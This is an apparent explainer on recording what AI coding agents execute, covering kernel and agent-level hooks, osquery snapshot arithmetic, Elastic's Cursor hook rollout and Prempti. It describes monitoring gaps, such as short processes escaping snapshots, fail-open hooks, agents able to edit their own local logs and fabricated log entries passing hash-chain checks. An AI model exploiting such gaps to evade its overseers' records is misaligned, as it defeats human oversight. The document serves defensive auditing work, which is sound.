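# Recording what coding agents execute: complete mediation and sampled observation

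## What it means to record every action of a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. A person types a request such as "fix the failing test", the model chooses each step, and the program around the model opens files, edits code and runs commands. Claude Code, OpenHands and SWE-agent all work this way. They act on real machines, often with the same file and network access as the person who started them, so the people responsible for those machines want a record of what the agents do.

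Policy documents now call for such records as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for autonomous agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during and after a run. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. That duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, and whether it covers a given agent depends on the agent's use. But as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Article 12 does not name the records that would settle any particular claim. There is therefore no agreed test for an operator's claim to log every action.

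### One tool call, followed down to the kernel

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The model responds with a tool call, a request that the agent program carries out for the model. This one runs the shell command that starts the project's tests, which take 60 seconds. The agent's own transcript gains one entry for the command and, a minute later, a second for its output.

This is ordinary behaviour for a coding agent. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 144 runs of software tasks using Claude Code with two different models. In each cycle, the agent program parsed the model's request, started a separate process inside an isolated container, collected the output and returned it to the model. Test runs took 73.3% of shell time with one model and 44.5% with the other. The average shell command lasted only four to six seconds, so a 60-second test run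 is long, though tool calls varied in length by three orders of magnitude. In 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row.

The test run in this example starts 200 helper processes that each run for 20 milliseconds, reads a settings file and opens a network connection. The transcript does not show any of these actions. A process is a running program with its own memory, and a process tree is a process together with every process it started, directly or through others. The agent program is at the top of this tree, with the shell, the test runner and then the 200 helpers below it. The helpers' running times add up to four seconds (200 × 0.02) out of the sixty seconds.

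None of these programs can reach the disk or the network directly. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, processes and network connections, and a program must request each one through a system call. On Linux, a program usually starts another in two steps: *fork* (or its relative *clone*) makes a new process, and *execve* loads a program into it. The test runner opens its settings file with *openat* and its network connection with *connect*. If each helper loads its own program, a log of only process creations, program starts and exits will contain 600 entries from the helpers alone, for a single command in the transcript.

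*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says the main weakness of logging inside an agent framework is that a single shell command can escape it. The paper's monitoring tool instead rebuilds the process tree from fork and execve events. MIT's teaching notes *System call interposition* (2025) describe system calls as a natural place to monitor because they already form a security boundary around files, processes and the network, and because a monitor there works without changes to the application, even a malicious one.

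A drawback of this boundary is that an observer cannot tell what a system call will do from its arguments alone. The name "settings.ini" refers to different files depending on the process's working directory. File descriptor 5 refers to whichever open file is at position 5 in the kernel's table for that process. A recorder that copies only the arguments may therefore be unable to identify the file.

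A recorder gets its information through hooks, which are points where a program or the kernel calls extra code, for example to log an action. A hook can be in the agent program, around the tool call, or in the kernel, where system calls arrive. A Linux Security Modules (LSM) hook is deeper in the kernel, where the kernel is about to act on an object it has already identified, such as the particular file that the name "settings.ini" refers to. Developers often attach their code to kernel hooks with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel.

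The position of the hook matters because what a guard approves or a recorder logs can change before the kernel acts on it, a flaw called the check-to-use race. A recorder that copies the name of the settings file too early may log one file while the kernel opens another.

LSM hooks avoid part of this problem but can miss some failed attempts. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of system auditing by Inam, Chen and colleagues, notes that the kernel reaches these hooks only after it has validated the arguments and applied its ordinary permission checks. If those checks deny the test run access to the settings file, a recorder at the LSM hook may have nothing to log, while one at the system call interface can record the attempt.

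### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

The idea that a system should catch every access comes from work on shared computers in the early 1970s. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine and write their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's finding that commercial systems could not withstand a malicious user. It proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to any program, data or device against a list of what the user may do.

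Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement the concept. The mechanism "must be tamper proof", because it protects nothing if an intruder can modify it. It "must always be invoked". If the system suspends checking for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements. It must also be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", since otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in every case.

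The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it fell short of a reference monitor because it was not always invoked. Whenever the program needed input or output, the operating system took over and suspended the confinement. Treating the operating system as the reference monitor did not meet the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

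In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when ordinary controls tend to be absent. They also wrote that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

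### What changes when the aim is only to record

Both texts are about access control. A reference monitor allows or denies an access before it takes place, and its work on that access is then finished. A recorder lets the access go ahead and produces evidence that somebody may need months later.

Failures are harder to notice in a recorder than in a system that refuses access by default. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that default because a mistake then locks out a legitimate user, who complains. When a recorder breaks, the agent can still pass its tests and make its next tool call, so the gap may stay hidden until an investigator needs the missing entry.

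A record also has to show more than whether an action happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the log at all, from fidelity, whether the log keeps enough detail to reconstruct it. Its example is a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. For the test run, an entry that recorded "opened a network connection" without the address would also lack fidelity. One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, no matter how many events the log holds.

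Anderson's requirements also apply to recording. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) discusses recording as part of security surveillance and asks for the ability to record "each direct and induced transaction" on behalf of a chosen user. The helpers in the example are induced transactions in this sense. Anderson also identifies a critical issue, which is how to protect the surveillance and stop anyone from bypassing it.

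Inam and colleagues rated existing ways of capturing audit logs against the three requirements. The table gives their ratings for four positions. The lowest position is the hypervisor, the software that runs a whole operating system as a virtual machine.

| Position of the recorder | Complete mediation | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | No evidence either way |
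| Kernel, system call interface | No evidence either way | No | No evidence either way |
| Kernel, security hooks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inside the application | No | No | No evidence either way |

The security hooks rate well largely because researchers have spent years checking that Linux calls them before every sensitive operation. Inam and colleagues found no comparable scrutiny of Linux's standard audit system, which works mainly at the system call interface. However, the ratings are for particular systems, and one of those behind the row for security hooks adds other protections, including a secure boot sequence. A recorder does not get those protections just by attaching to an LSM hook.

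### Sampled observation

Recording everything uses a lot of resources and is unnecessary for many purposes. Anderson acknowledged this in 1972, writing that "all possible system events are interesting (but not simultaneously) some of the time". Sampled observation means looking only at some moments or some records and inferring the rest. Its most common form is polling, which reads the state of the system at intervals instead of recording each event.

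Polling takes little compute because its overhead depends mostly on elapsed time. The AgentCgroup study read processor and memory use once a second. At that rate, the 60-second test run needs about sixty readings, whether it starts two helpers or two thousand. An event recorder's overhead grows with the number of events and peaks when the machine is busiest.

Sampling saves work but can miss short-lived activity. A 20-millisecond helper can start and finish between two readings a second apart, so that neither reading records it. The section on periodic snapshots works out the odds. This mattered less for memory use in that study, since the bursts lasted one to two seconds. The study logged the type and timing of every tool call rather than sampling them, which is practical when there are few.

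Others discard records after capturing them. Inam and colleagues tested eight published methods for thinning out audit logs, and the most aggressive removed 87.3% of the volume. They also found that software tended to be worse at spotting anomalies in logs thinned by the methods that saved the most space. A thinned or sampled log is still useful for estimating typical load, but it is poor evidence that something did not happen, such as a helper opening a network connection.

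### Five ways a log can fail

A recorder may fail to observe an action, record it wrongly, or drop the record before storing it. Somebody may alter the record afterwards. Even a correct, intact record may lack a usable link to the agent that caused the action. These failures have different causes, and fixing one often does nothing for the others.

The agent's transcript omits the 200 helpers because its hook surrounds the tool call, not the processes below it. Protecting the transcript better would not add them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, lists completeness as a non-goal. It guarantees the integrity of events that reach the recorder, but not that every event reaches it. Zhao argues that a claim to log every external action needs a second record, which the agent does not write and which every such action must reach, and that an auditor should then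 check each record against the other. For the network connection in the example, a gateway outside the machine could supply that second record, provided that no traffic can bypass it.

Wrong records can come from a check-to-use race, a truncated copy of the data, or the program that writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) modified an agent program called aider so that, in 14 runs, it added to its own log a sentence the model had never produced. The log carried a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits can be detected. The chain verified in every run because the false sentence was part of the log as first written.

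Event loss occurs when a recorder observes events but drops them before storing them. It typically happens when events enter a buffer faster than another program empties it, as they can during a burst of 200 short processes. A recorder can at least report its own losses. For example, the tool described in *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) marks records it had to truncate and flags lost bytes.

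Records can lose actions even without heavy load. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released and found that its records lacked tool calls the model had made in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, or a call with an argument SWE-agent didn't accept, the program refused the reply and saved neither the reply nor the refusal, so the records looked complete. Across five agent programs, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them SWE-agent's. Nothing inside a record shows whether it is one of the 33.

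Missing entries can also lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that something never happened. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which a company requires a person to approve certain emails before they are sent, and one hour of the approval log was lost during a storage migration. An auditor who finds no approval for an email from that hour cannot report a violation, because someone may have approved the email and the record was lost.

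A log kept as an ordinary file is easy to alter later. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple JSON text log without the protections that operating systems give their own logs, and a malicious tool can overwrite it. Nian and colleagues grade log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained, and signed so that a third party can verify the log. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that thirteen kept no record an outsider could check without trusting the agent program. The other three kept only an append-only log that the agent program itself wrote.

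Reading a log carefully is a weak substitute for protecting it from tampering. When the same researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, one model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the clean ones. Even a well-protected log has a tamper window, which is the time or number of records between an event and the point when its record is stored where an intruder can't reach it.

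Attribution means linking a recorded action to the agent, session and model response that caused it. A kernel record of the network connection typically gives a process number and a user account, and neither identifies a model response. An investigator can use the process tree to trace a helper back through the test runner and the shell to the agent program. This does not always work because some effects of an agent's work occur later and outside its process tree, as Bao and colleagues stress.

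It is also hard to attribute actions when an agent and a person can use the same account. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, a signed agent log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a path its log did not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that receives permissions a principal, and described it as "the unit of accountability". An agent that runs under a developer's account is not a separate principal, so the kernel attributes everything it does to the developer. Giving the agent its own account would separate its actions from the developer's, but it would not distinguish one session from another or show which of the model's responses started the test run.

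## Periodic snapshots: osquery and the arithmetic of sampling

osquery is a monitoring tool that presents the state of a computer as a set of database tables. An administrator reads them in SQL, the standard language for database queries, and the query `SELECT * FROM processes;` returns one row for each running process. The tool builds those rows when the query arrives, from the processes that exist at that moment. This is polling, and the documentation calls it "lossy". According to the documentation, the table will never include a command like `ps`, which runs for only a fraction of a moment. The chance is in fact small rather than zero, and it depends on how long the process lives and how often the query runs.

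### How snapshots become a log

osquery's background service, osqueryd, runs each scheduled query at an interval set in seconds, up to one week. The first time a query runs, osqueryd logs every row as "added". After that it logs only the differences from the previous result, marking rows as "added" or "removed". An administrator can instead choose snapshot mode, which logs the complete result every time and can produce a lot of output.

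The log of differences records which processes appeared or disappeared between queries, so reading it as a log of process starts and exits is misleading. In a sample from osquery's logging guide, process 97650 disappears and process 97830 appears, both running the same program. Both lines have the same timestamp, which is the time of the query. The old process may have stopped, and the new one started, at any point since the previous query. Helpers that start and exit between two queries don't appear in the log.

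Suppose a query runs every 10 seconds during the 60-second test run. The test runner appears in about six snapshots, which the default log reduces to one "added" line and one "removed" line. Six consecutive appearances mean that it ran for between 50 and 70 seconds. A helper that ran for 20 milliseconds but appears in one snapshot could, on this evidence, have run for up to 20 seconds.

### The chance of seeing a short process

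osquery's introductory guide has a simpler case, a query that lists USB devices about every 60 seconds. If someone inserts a memory stick and leaves it in for 60 seconds, it appears in the log. A stick that stays in for 15 seconds appears only if the query happens to run during those 15 seconds. If the person's timing has nothing to do with the schedule, the chance is 15/60, or 25%.

The same reasoning works for a process with lifetime *d* and snapshots every *T* seconds. The process starts somewhere in the gap between two snapshots, and if it is shorter than the gap, the next snapshot includes it only if it started within the last *d* seconds. When every starting point is equally likely, the probability of this is *d*/*T*. A process that lives for *T* seconds or longer cannot fit between two snapshots, so its probability is 1:

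P(seen) = min(1, *d*/*T*)

With snapshots every 10 seconds, each 20-millisecond helper has a 0.2% chance of appearing in one. On average, the snapshots include 0.4 of the 200 helpers. If the helpers start independently, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%.

| Time between snapshots | Chance of seeing a given helper | Average number of helpers seen | Chance of seeing any helper | Average appearances of the test runner |
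|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0006% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 10 seconds | 0.2% | 0.4 | 33% | 6 |
| 1 second | 2% | 4 | 98% | 60 |
| 20 milliseconds | 100% | 200 | 100% | 3,000 |

The one-hour interval in the first row is realistic, since osquery's *Command-line flags* gives it as the default for queries that don't set their own. At that interval, even the test runner has only a 1.7% chance of appearing in a snapshot.

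Shortening the interval from 10 seconds to one makes it almost certain that at least one helper appears in a snapshot, which is enough for an investigator to learn that the test runner starts other programs. However, the snapshots still miss about 196 of the 200 helpers. If only one helper opened the network connection, the chance of catching that helper is 2%. Catching every helper for certain would take 50 snapshots a second, or 3,000 over the whole run. An event recorder would need only 600 entries to cover the same helpers, with their exact start and exit times.

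The chance of seeing any of the helpers depends on when they run, although the averages in the table do not. If the test runner starts all 200 at the same instant, a snapshot includes either all of them or none, and with a 10-second interval the chance of seeing any is 0.2%. If they run one after another without a pause, they fill four continuous seconds and the chance is 40%.

The formula also fails when start times depend on the schedule. If a job starts once a minute and a query runs at exactly the same interval, the snapshots may include every run of the job or none. By default, osquery adjusts its intervals by up to 10% to stop queries with the same interval from running together, which also makes an exact match with another timer less likely.

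Malicious software can be harder to catch, because it may remove its traces quickly to escape periodic checks. *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017) calls these transient attacks. For a related monitor that checked only once, after a fixed delay, the thesis recommends several checks at random intervals. Random timing makes a check harder to predict, but the chance of catching a short process stays close to *d*/*T*.

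### What frequent snapshots cost

Moon's thesis also tests this arithmetic experimentally, on changes to kernel memory rather than on processes. The experiment altered a table in the kernel 500 times, restoring it after a set delay, while separate hardware took periodic snapshots of the memory. With snapshots one second apart, the monitor detected no more than 5% of the changes that lasted under 50 milliseconds and about half of those that lasted 500 milliseconds, as the formula predicts.

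Moon also found that snapshots every 50 milliseconds slowed a memory benchmark by 17.5% on average, compared with 0.5% for intervals longer than a second. A second monitor, which watched traffic to memory continuously, detected every change without a discernible slowdown. These figures show how quickly the overhead of polling can rise when the aim is to catch brief events, but they don't measure the overhead of listing processes, because they come from a small embedded computer and a monitor that copied about a megabyte each time.

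osquery limits how far an administrator can go in this direction. By default, a watchdog restarts the part of the program that runs queries if it exceeds 10% of processor capacity for 12 seconds or uses more than 200 MB of memory. A query that uses too many resources can then drop off the schedule for a day. An overambitious polling interval may therefore end up producing a gap of 24 hours.

### Event-based tables

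For short-lived activity, osquery has a second kind of table, with names ending in `_events`. A component called a publisher receives events from the operating system as they happen and passes them to subscribers, which save the details in a local database. A query on `process_events` still runs at intervals, but it reads these saved rows, so the interval affects only how soon an event reaches the log. In a sample entry from osquery's auditing guide, `curl` starts nine seconds before the service logs it.

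On Linux, the process events come either from the kernel's audit system, which reports calls such as *execve*, or from eBPF on newer kernels. With process events switched on, all 200 helpers should be in the log, since each loads its own program. The network connection needs a separate table, `socket_events`, which osquery leaves off even when process auditing is on because it can add considerable load. An administrator must also opt in to monitoring access to files such as the settings file.

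Events can still go missing after capture. By default, osquery keeps only the 50,000 most recent events while it waits for a query to collect them. At 200 program starts a minute, one agent running tests nonstop would reach that limit in a little over four hours. Five such agents on one machine would reach it in 50 minutes, so an hourly query would miss some events. According to the auditing guide, osquery also slows its reading when more than 4,096 audit records are waiting, and the kernel may then run out of buffer space and drop events. In that case, osquery logs a warning that some may be lost.

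### Reviewing a random share of the records

Coding agents can produce far more records than people can check, so even an organisation with a complete log may review only a random share of it. If it reviews 1% of the records, and a single harmful act produces one record, the reviewer has a 1% chance of finding it.

Random review selects records regardless of how long the action took, so the 20-millisecond helper is as likely to be selected as the 60-second test runner. If the log has one entry for each of the 200 helpers, a 1% sample includes two of them on average and at least one about 87% of the time. This is much better than taking snapshots every 10 seconds, but it requires a recorder that captured the helpers.

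A reviewer is much more likely to find an act that occurs repeatedly. If the reviewer checks a share *s* of records and the act occurs *k* times, the chance of finding at least one instance is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. With a 1% review, that chance is about 63% for 100 instances and reaches 95% at about 300.

These figures hold only if the reviewer draws each record independently and recognises every harmful act on sight. If the reviewer instead draws 1% of whole sessions, and all 100 instances are in one session, the chance of finding any of them falls to 1%. A reviewer who draws records independently but recognises only half of the harmful acts would find at least one of the 100 about 39% of the time.

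A review that finds no instance of an act still gives some information about how common the act is. If a fraction *p* of records show the act, a random sample of *n* records misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

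A reviewer who finds no case in 3,000 random records can therefore put the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The number of cases this allows depends on the size of the log. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* (2026) describes a log of that many events from coding agents used by the software company's own developers. A rate of 0.1% in that log would be 13,000 cases. The true number could also be zero, and a clean sample of 3,000 is not enough to tell.

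Lowering the limit to 100 cases would require reviewing about 390,000 of those records. To rule out even a single case with 95% confidence, the reviewer would have to read 95% of the log, or more than 12 million records. The result would still cover only what the recorder stored. In the *Hearsay* experiments, SWE-agent failed to save some tool calls, so no sample of its records would contain them.

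### What sampling is good for

Sampling is much better at estimating common behaviour than at finding rare acts. Elastic found that its agents' file reads outnumbered their shell commands by about four to one. A random sample of 3,000 events of those two types would typically put the ratio between 3.7 and 4.4 to one. A log ten times as long would need a sample of almost the same size for an equally precise estimate.

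Snapshots of processes can also produce good estimates, but they measure running time rather than the number of processes. The test runner runs for 60 seconds and the helpers for a combined four, so on average it appears 15 times as often as all of them together. This weighting suits someone who wants to know which programs keep a machine busy. Over 1,000 such test runs, snapshots every 10 seconds would include about 400 helpers, enough to estimate their total running time to within about 10% if the helpers start independently. Listing the programs the agent ran would need a different method.

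Polling also suits things that last, such as installed software and settings. Their lifetime *d* is hours or months, so even infrequent snapshots will find them. osquery comes with ready-made sets of queries for this, including one that checks for changes in security settings and another that tracks installed packages. An interval counts only the time the service has been running, so a daily check on a laptop that sleeps at night may run only once every few days.

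Snapshots can detect changes that some event recorders miss. Elastic's *The security signal log tailing can't see* (2026) describes a setting that tells npm, a package manager for JavaScript, to ignore very new releases, because a release that an attacker has tampered with is most dangerous when it is new. Elastic wanted to know when someone deleted this setting, but its log collector reacted only to new lines in a file and could not detect a deletion. The company instead takes a snapshot of the settings file every six hours. This will catch any deletion that lasts at least six hours, but a deletion that lasts half an hour has only about an 8% chance of being caught.

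An inventory can also show that another recorder has stopped working. Elastic records its agents' tool calls through hooks in the agent program, but a developer with administrator rights can remove those hooks. Elastic recommends also using a tool such as osquery to find machines that have the agent installed but send no hook events.

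## Hooks in the agent program: 13 million tool calls at Elastic

Elastic's hook events come from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Cursor can start an outside program at set points in the agent's loop, such as before a shell command runs, after the agent edits a file or when a session ends. It sends the program a JSON description of the event. At some of these points, Cursor waits for the program's reply, which determines whether the action goes ahead.

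### From a shell command to a searchable log

One of Elastic's published sample log entries, which closely resembles the test run in the running example, records an agent in Cursor's command-line version running `npm test`. After the model requests the command, and before running it, Cursor starts Elastic's script, about 280 lines long, as a separate process. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, the script receives the full command, the working directory, IDs for the conversation and the current turn, the model's name and the user's email address.

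The script returns a response that allows the command to run. It then builds a log entry from the description, adds the time and the machine's name, and appends it as a single line to a file in the developer's home directory. When the tests finish a minute later, Cursor runs the script again and passes it the command's output and duration. Another event reports whether the tool call succeeded. One test run therefore adds three lines to the file.

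Elastic already had a log collector on its employees' machines, called Elastic Agent, which is not a coding agent. It reads each new log line and sends it to Elasticsearch, the company's search database. A security analyst can then use one short query to list every shell command that coding agents ran on a given machine, or every machine where a coding agent read a file ending in `.pem`, which often holds private keys. Queries return at most 1,000 rows unless the analyst raises the limit, so a result of exactly 1,000 rows is probably incomplete even if the log is complete.

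Elastic spent more time on the format of the entries than on shipping them. The first version of the script saved little more than Cursor's original description of each event, in which the location of the command could vary by event type. The current version copies the command, file path and tool name into fixed fields. It also keeps the original description, so when a Cursor update added details to its events, the log already included them.

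An entry logged before a command runs shows only that the agent asked to run it. The developer may decline, or another hook may block or change the command. In one of Cursor's examples, a hook replaces `npm install` with the stricter `npm ci`. The entry logged after a shell command contains the command that Cursor executed, so an investigator needs both entries.

Hook entries are good for attribution because the conversation ID links a command to a session even when the developer and the agent share an account. Matching the entries for a single command is harder. Cursor's documentation lists a tool call ID in the general tool events but not in the events for shell commands. The AgentCgroup measurements showed that agents often run the same test command several times in a row. Within one turn, the "before" entries for those runs could be identical except for their times.

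### Two months of events

Elastic tested the script on one laptop for about six weeks and began rolling it out to the whole company in May 2026. Within a week, it had logged nearly a million events. After two months, the log held more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users, or roughly 200 events per machine per day. Almost a fifth came from Cursor's command-line version, far more than Elastic would have guessed from the number of installations.

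The number of separate tool calls is probably well below 13 million, because a shell command normally produces three events and a file read produces two. The most common event was the one that occurs after any successful tool call, and the second most common was the one before a file read.

The four-to-one ratio of file reads to shell commands surprised people at Elastic, who had expected coding agents to mainly run commands. However, the ratio counts only reads made with the agent's own file-reading tool. When the test runner opens its settings file, Cursor fires no hook, because the read happens inside a program that the shell command started. For the same reason, the search for `.pem` files finds keys that agents opened directly but misses those opened by a test suite or a build script, unless the command includes the file's name.

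Hooks did give Elastic information that would be hard to get from a list of processes. Coding agents can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, and each server offering these tools may belong to a different third party. Elastic had previously relied on developers to mention the servers they used. The log showed more than 300 servers, 86% of which had only one or two users each.

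Elastic decided not to log file contents, prompts or model responses, and told its developers so before the rollout. Cursor passes a file's full contents to the hook before every read. Each log entry also keeps Cursor's original description of the event, so Elastic keeps its promise only if the script removes the file contents first. The entries show in detail how individual engineers work, so only a small team can query them.

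### Why the script approves before it logs

Elastic wanted to observe its agents without blocking anything. However, Cursor's only event for a file read waits for a reply, as does the event that reports a shell command before it runs. The script has to answer these events, though it always approves. If it first tried to write to a full disk, a developer's agent could stall for a reason unrelated to the task. The script therefore sends its approval before it does any work on files.

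If a Cursor hook crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid reply, the action goes ahead by default, which is called failing open. An administrator can make an individual hook fail closed, so that a failure blocks the action, by using the `failClosed` setting. Elastic kept the default so that the worst result of a bug in its script would be a missing log line and not "a blocked engineer". The company argues that an agent rollout that slows developers down "gets uninstalled".

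This is a sensible choice for a company that wants broad visibility, but it weakens any claim that the log is complete. If the script failed on one event in a thousand, the log for those two months would be missing about 13,000 lines, and the developers would have no reason to notice. Elastic recommends measuring such failures and says that events for failed tool calls revealed some of them after agent updates.

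Missing lines are hard to find later because the sample entry has no sequence number that would reveal a gap. Each command triggers several events, so an "after" entry without a matching "before" entry suggests that a line is missing. But if the script fails on all of a command's events, there are no entries to compare. For Claude Code, Elastic instead uses the agent's built-in reporting, which, according to Niemi, includes a sequence number in every event. That reporting is off by default, and when turned on, it omits the details of tool calls unless an administrator chooses to include them.

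An organisation that needed to show that no shell command ran unrecorded would have to reverse Elastic's order. Its script would write the entry, confirm that it was stored, and only then approve the command, with `failClosed` switched on. A broken recorder would then stop the agent, and the fault would be noticed because the developer would complain. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this as an advantage of refusing access by default. However, a full disk could halt work across the company.

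Failing closed also cannot prevent an action when the hook runs after it. Elastic's log records file edits only after they are made. Cursor has a general hook that runs before every type of tool call, including edits, but Elastic does not collect that event.

### Hooks that never ran

`failClosed` has no effect if Cursor has not loaded the hook. During the rollout, Elastic's deployment software reported success on every machine while no events arrived. Cursor read its hook settings only at start-up, so any copy left open was still using the old settings. Elastic's deployment software now detects a running copy of Cursor and asks the developer to restart it.

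In its documentation, Cursor says instead that the editor watches its settings files and reloads them automatically, but suggests a restart if the hooks still don't load. Cursor may have changed this since Elastic's rollout, or the automatic reload may not work in every case. Either way, the presence of a settings file doesn't prove that recording has started.

Elastic also lost time because Cursor split the path to the script at spaces. On macOS, the obvious place for the script was a folder called "Application Support". A script stored there never ran, and Cursor gave no warning. Elastic moved it to a folder without a space in its path. The company also recommends testing the setup by giving the agent a trivial request and checking that a new line appears in the log.

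Elastic had no central software for managing its Linux machines, so it used Cursor's own administration console instead. The console can send a hook command to every client in the company's account but cannot send files, so Elastic put a compressed copy of the script in the command, along with a fingerprint of the correct version. Each time a hook fires, the command checks the installed script against the fingerprint and replaces it if it is missing or out of date. If the replacement fails, the agent continues and the log is missing an entry.

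This method reaches only people logged in through the company's account. A developer who uses a personal Cursor account on one of these machines never receives the hooks, so the log omits that work.

### Who controls the hooks and the log

Elastic acknowledges that its system relies heavily on the developers it observes. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script and, on macOS, can also change the local log file before the collector ships it. A coding agent usually runs under the developer's account, so it may be able to change the file too. Protected storage would shorten the time in which the file can be changed, but the log would still lack any event that the script never wrote.

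Elastic describes the system as tamper-evident across the company, but not tamper-proof. If a machine remains active but stops sending hook events, security staff have a reason to investigate. With an average of 200 events a day, a day without any is easy to notice on a busy machine. The cause may be harmless, for example if the developer has stopped using Cursor, and an osquery inventory can help by showing whether the editor is still installed. Looking for missing activity would not catch a machine that left out a single line and sent the rest.

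The vendor decides which events hooks can record, and can change that set. Early in 2026, a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor CLI doesn't send all events defined in hooks* confirmed that the command-line version supported only the two events for shell commands. A company that relied on hooks at the time would have had no record of the files that version read. By the time Elastic described its deployment, the command-line version fired the same hooks as the editor.

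Coverage can also depend on where the agent runs. Cursor's cloud agents work on remote machines and sometimes begin by exploring a project in a read-only environment. Hooks do not run during this exploration, so the log is missing any file reads from it. Cloud agents also do not run hooks from a developer's home directory, although they do run hooks stored with the project.

Elastic says its log can't show the prompt or the model's reasoning. If hidden instructions in a file misled an agent, the log would show what the agent did next but not why. Cursor now documents hooks for prompts, responses and reasoning, so a company could collect them. The resulting record of its employees' work would be far more sensitive, and Elastic says leaving out such content made the rollout easier to accept.

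### Prempti and the limits of a declared action

Falco is an open-source security tool that normally watches system calls on servers. In May 2026, its developers released Prempti, an experimental project that applies Falco's rules to coding agents. Grasso, in *Introducing Prempti*, describes a service that runs alongside the agent without administrator rights or kernel code. Before each tool call, a hook passes the request to Falco, which checks it against a set of rules. Depending on the result, Prempti allows the call, blocks it, or leaves the decision to the developer.

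In this mode, which is the default, Prempti can block calls as well as record them. Its answer depends on the rules, so it must check them before answering, whereas Elastic's script answers first and does its work afterwards. Prempti also has a monitor mode that applies the same rules and writes the same log but allows every call. Grasso recommends starting with this mode to learn what an agent normally does before blocking anything.

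The rules are most reliable when a request has separate fields. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* rates Prempti's coverage as strongest for tools that read, write or edit files, where the file's path is its own field. A shell command is a single piece of text, so a rule has to search it for patterns. One of Grasso's sample rules looks for three patterns to block commands that feed text straight into a shell. The version published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, looks for seven. Incomplete patterns matter less for a recorder, because the log contains the command's text whether or not it matches a rule.

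Grasso acknowledges that Prempti records each tool call "as declared by the agent" but none of the system calls that follow from it. If an agent creates and runs a harmful program, Prempti records the commands that compile it (`gcc main.c -o main`) and start it (`./main`), but nothing that the program then does. Grasso recommends Falco's kernel-based tools for that.

The test run has the same problem, though nothing in it is malicious. Prempti would record the command that starts the tests, and Elastic's script would record the command and its duration of 60 seconds. Neither log would include the 200 helpers, the settings file or the address of the network connection. Snapshots every 10 seconds would have a 33% chance of including one of the helpers. But the hooks would record the test command even if it finished in 20 milliseconds, because they respond to the request, regardless of how long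 the process runs.

Prempti includes two commands that help detect software that is installed but silent. The `health` command sends a made-up event through the system and checks that the expected verdict comes back, and another command reports the hook's status. An administrator should still run a real session, because only that shows that the agent calls the hook when it acts. Falco notes that Prempti's logs stay on the developer's machine unless someone sets up forwarding. Without forwarding, there is no central record to show that a machine has stopped reporting.

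For now, Prempti works only with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* says that Claude Code fires hooks before and after every tool call, except calls to a tool named EndConversation. If the program behaves as documented, a recorder that uses these hooks can capture nearly every tool call, but the program must first recognise a request as a tool call. In the *Hearsay* experiments, SWE-agent rejected some of its model's replies before carrying out any of the calls in them, and a hook around tool calls might never fire in such a case.

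### Completeness over machines and runs

A log can contain every tool call from the machines it covers and still miss other machines entirely. Suppose hooks captured every call on 1,100 machines, while another 100 equally busy machines ran coding agents without hooks. The log would lack about 8% of the company's tool calls, and nobody could detect the gap from its entries. Elastic's figure of more than 1,100 machines includes only those that sent events, so measuring coverage requires a separate count of the machines that ran agents.

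An inventory gives only an approximate count. It may include machines where nobody uses the agent, and it can miss agents it has no rule for. It cannot detect which account a developer is using unless someone has written a query for that. An organisation that claims to log all its agents' actions should therefore state how it counted the agents and how it recorded their tool calls.

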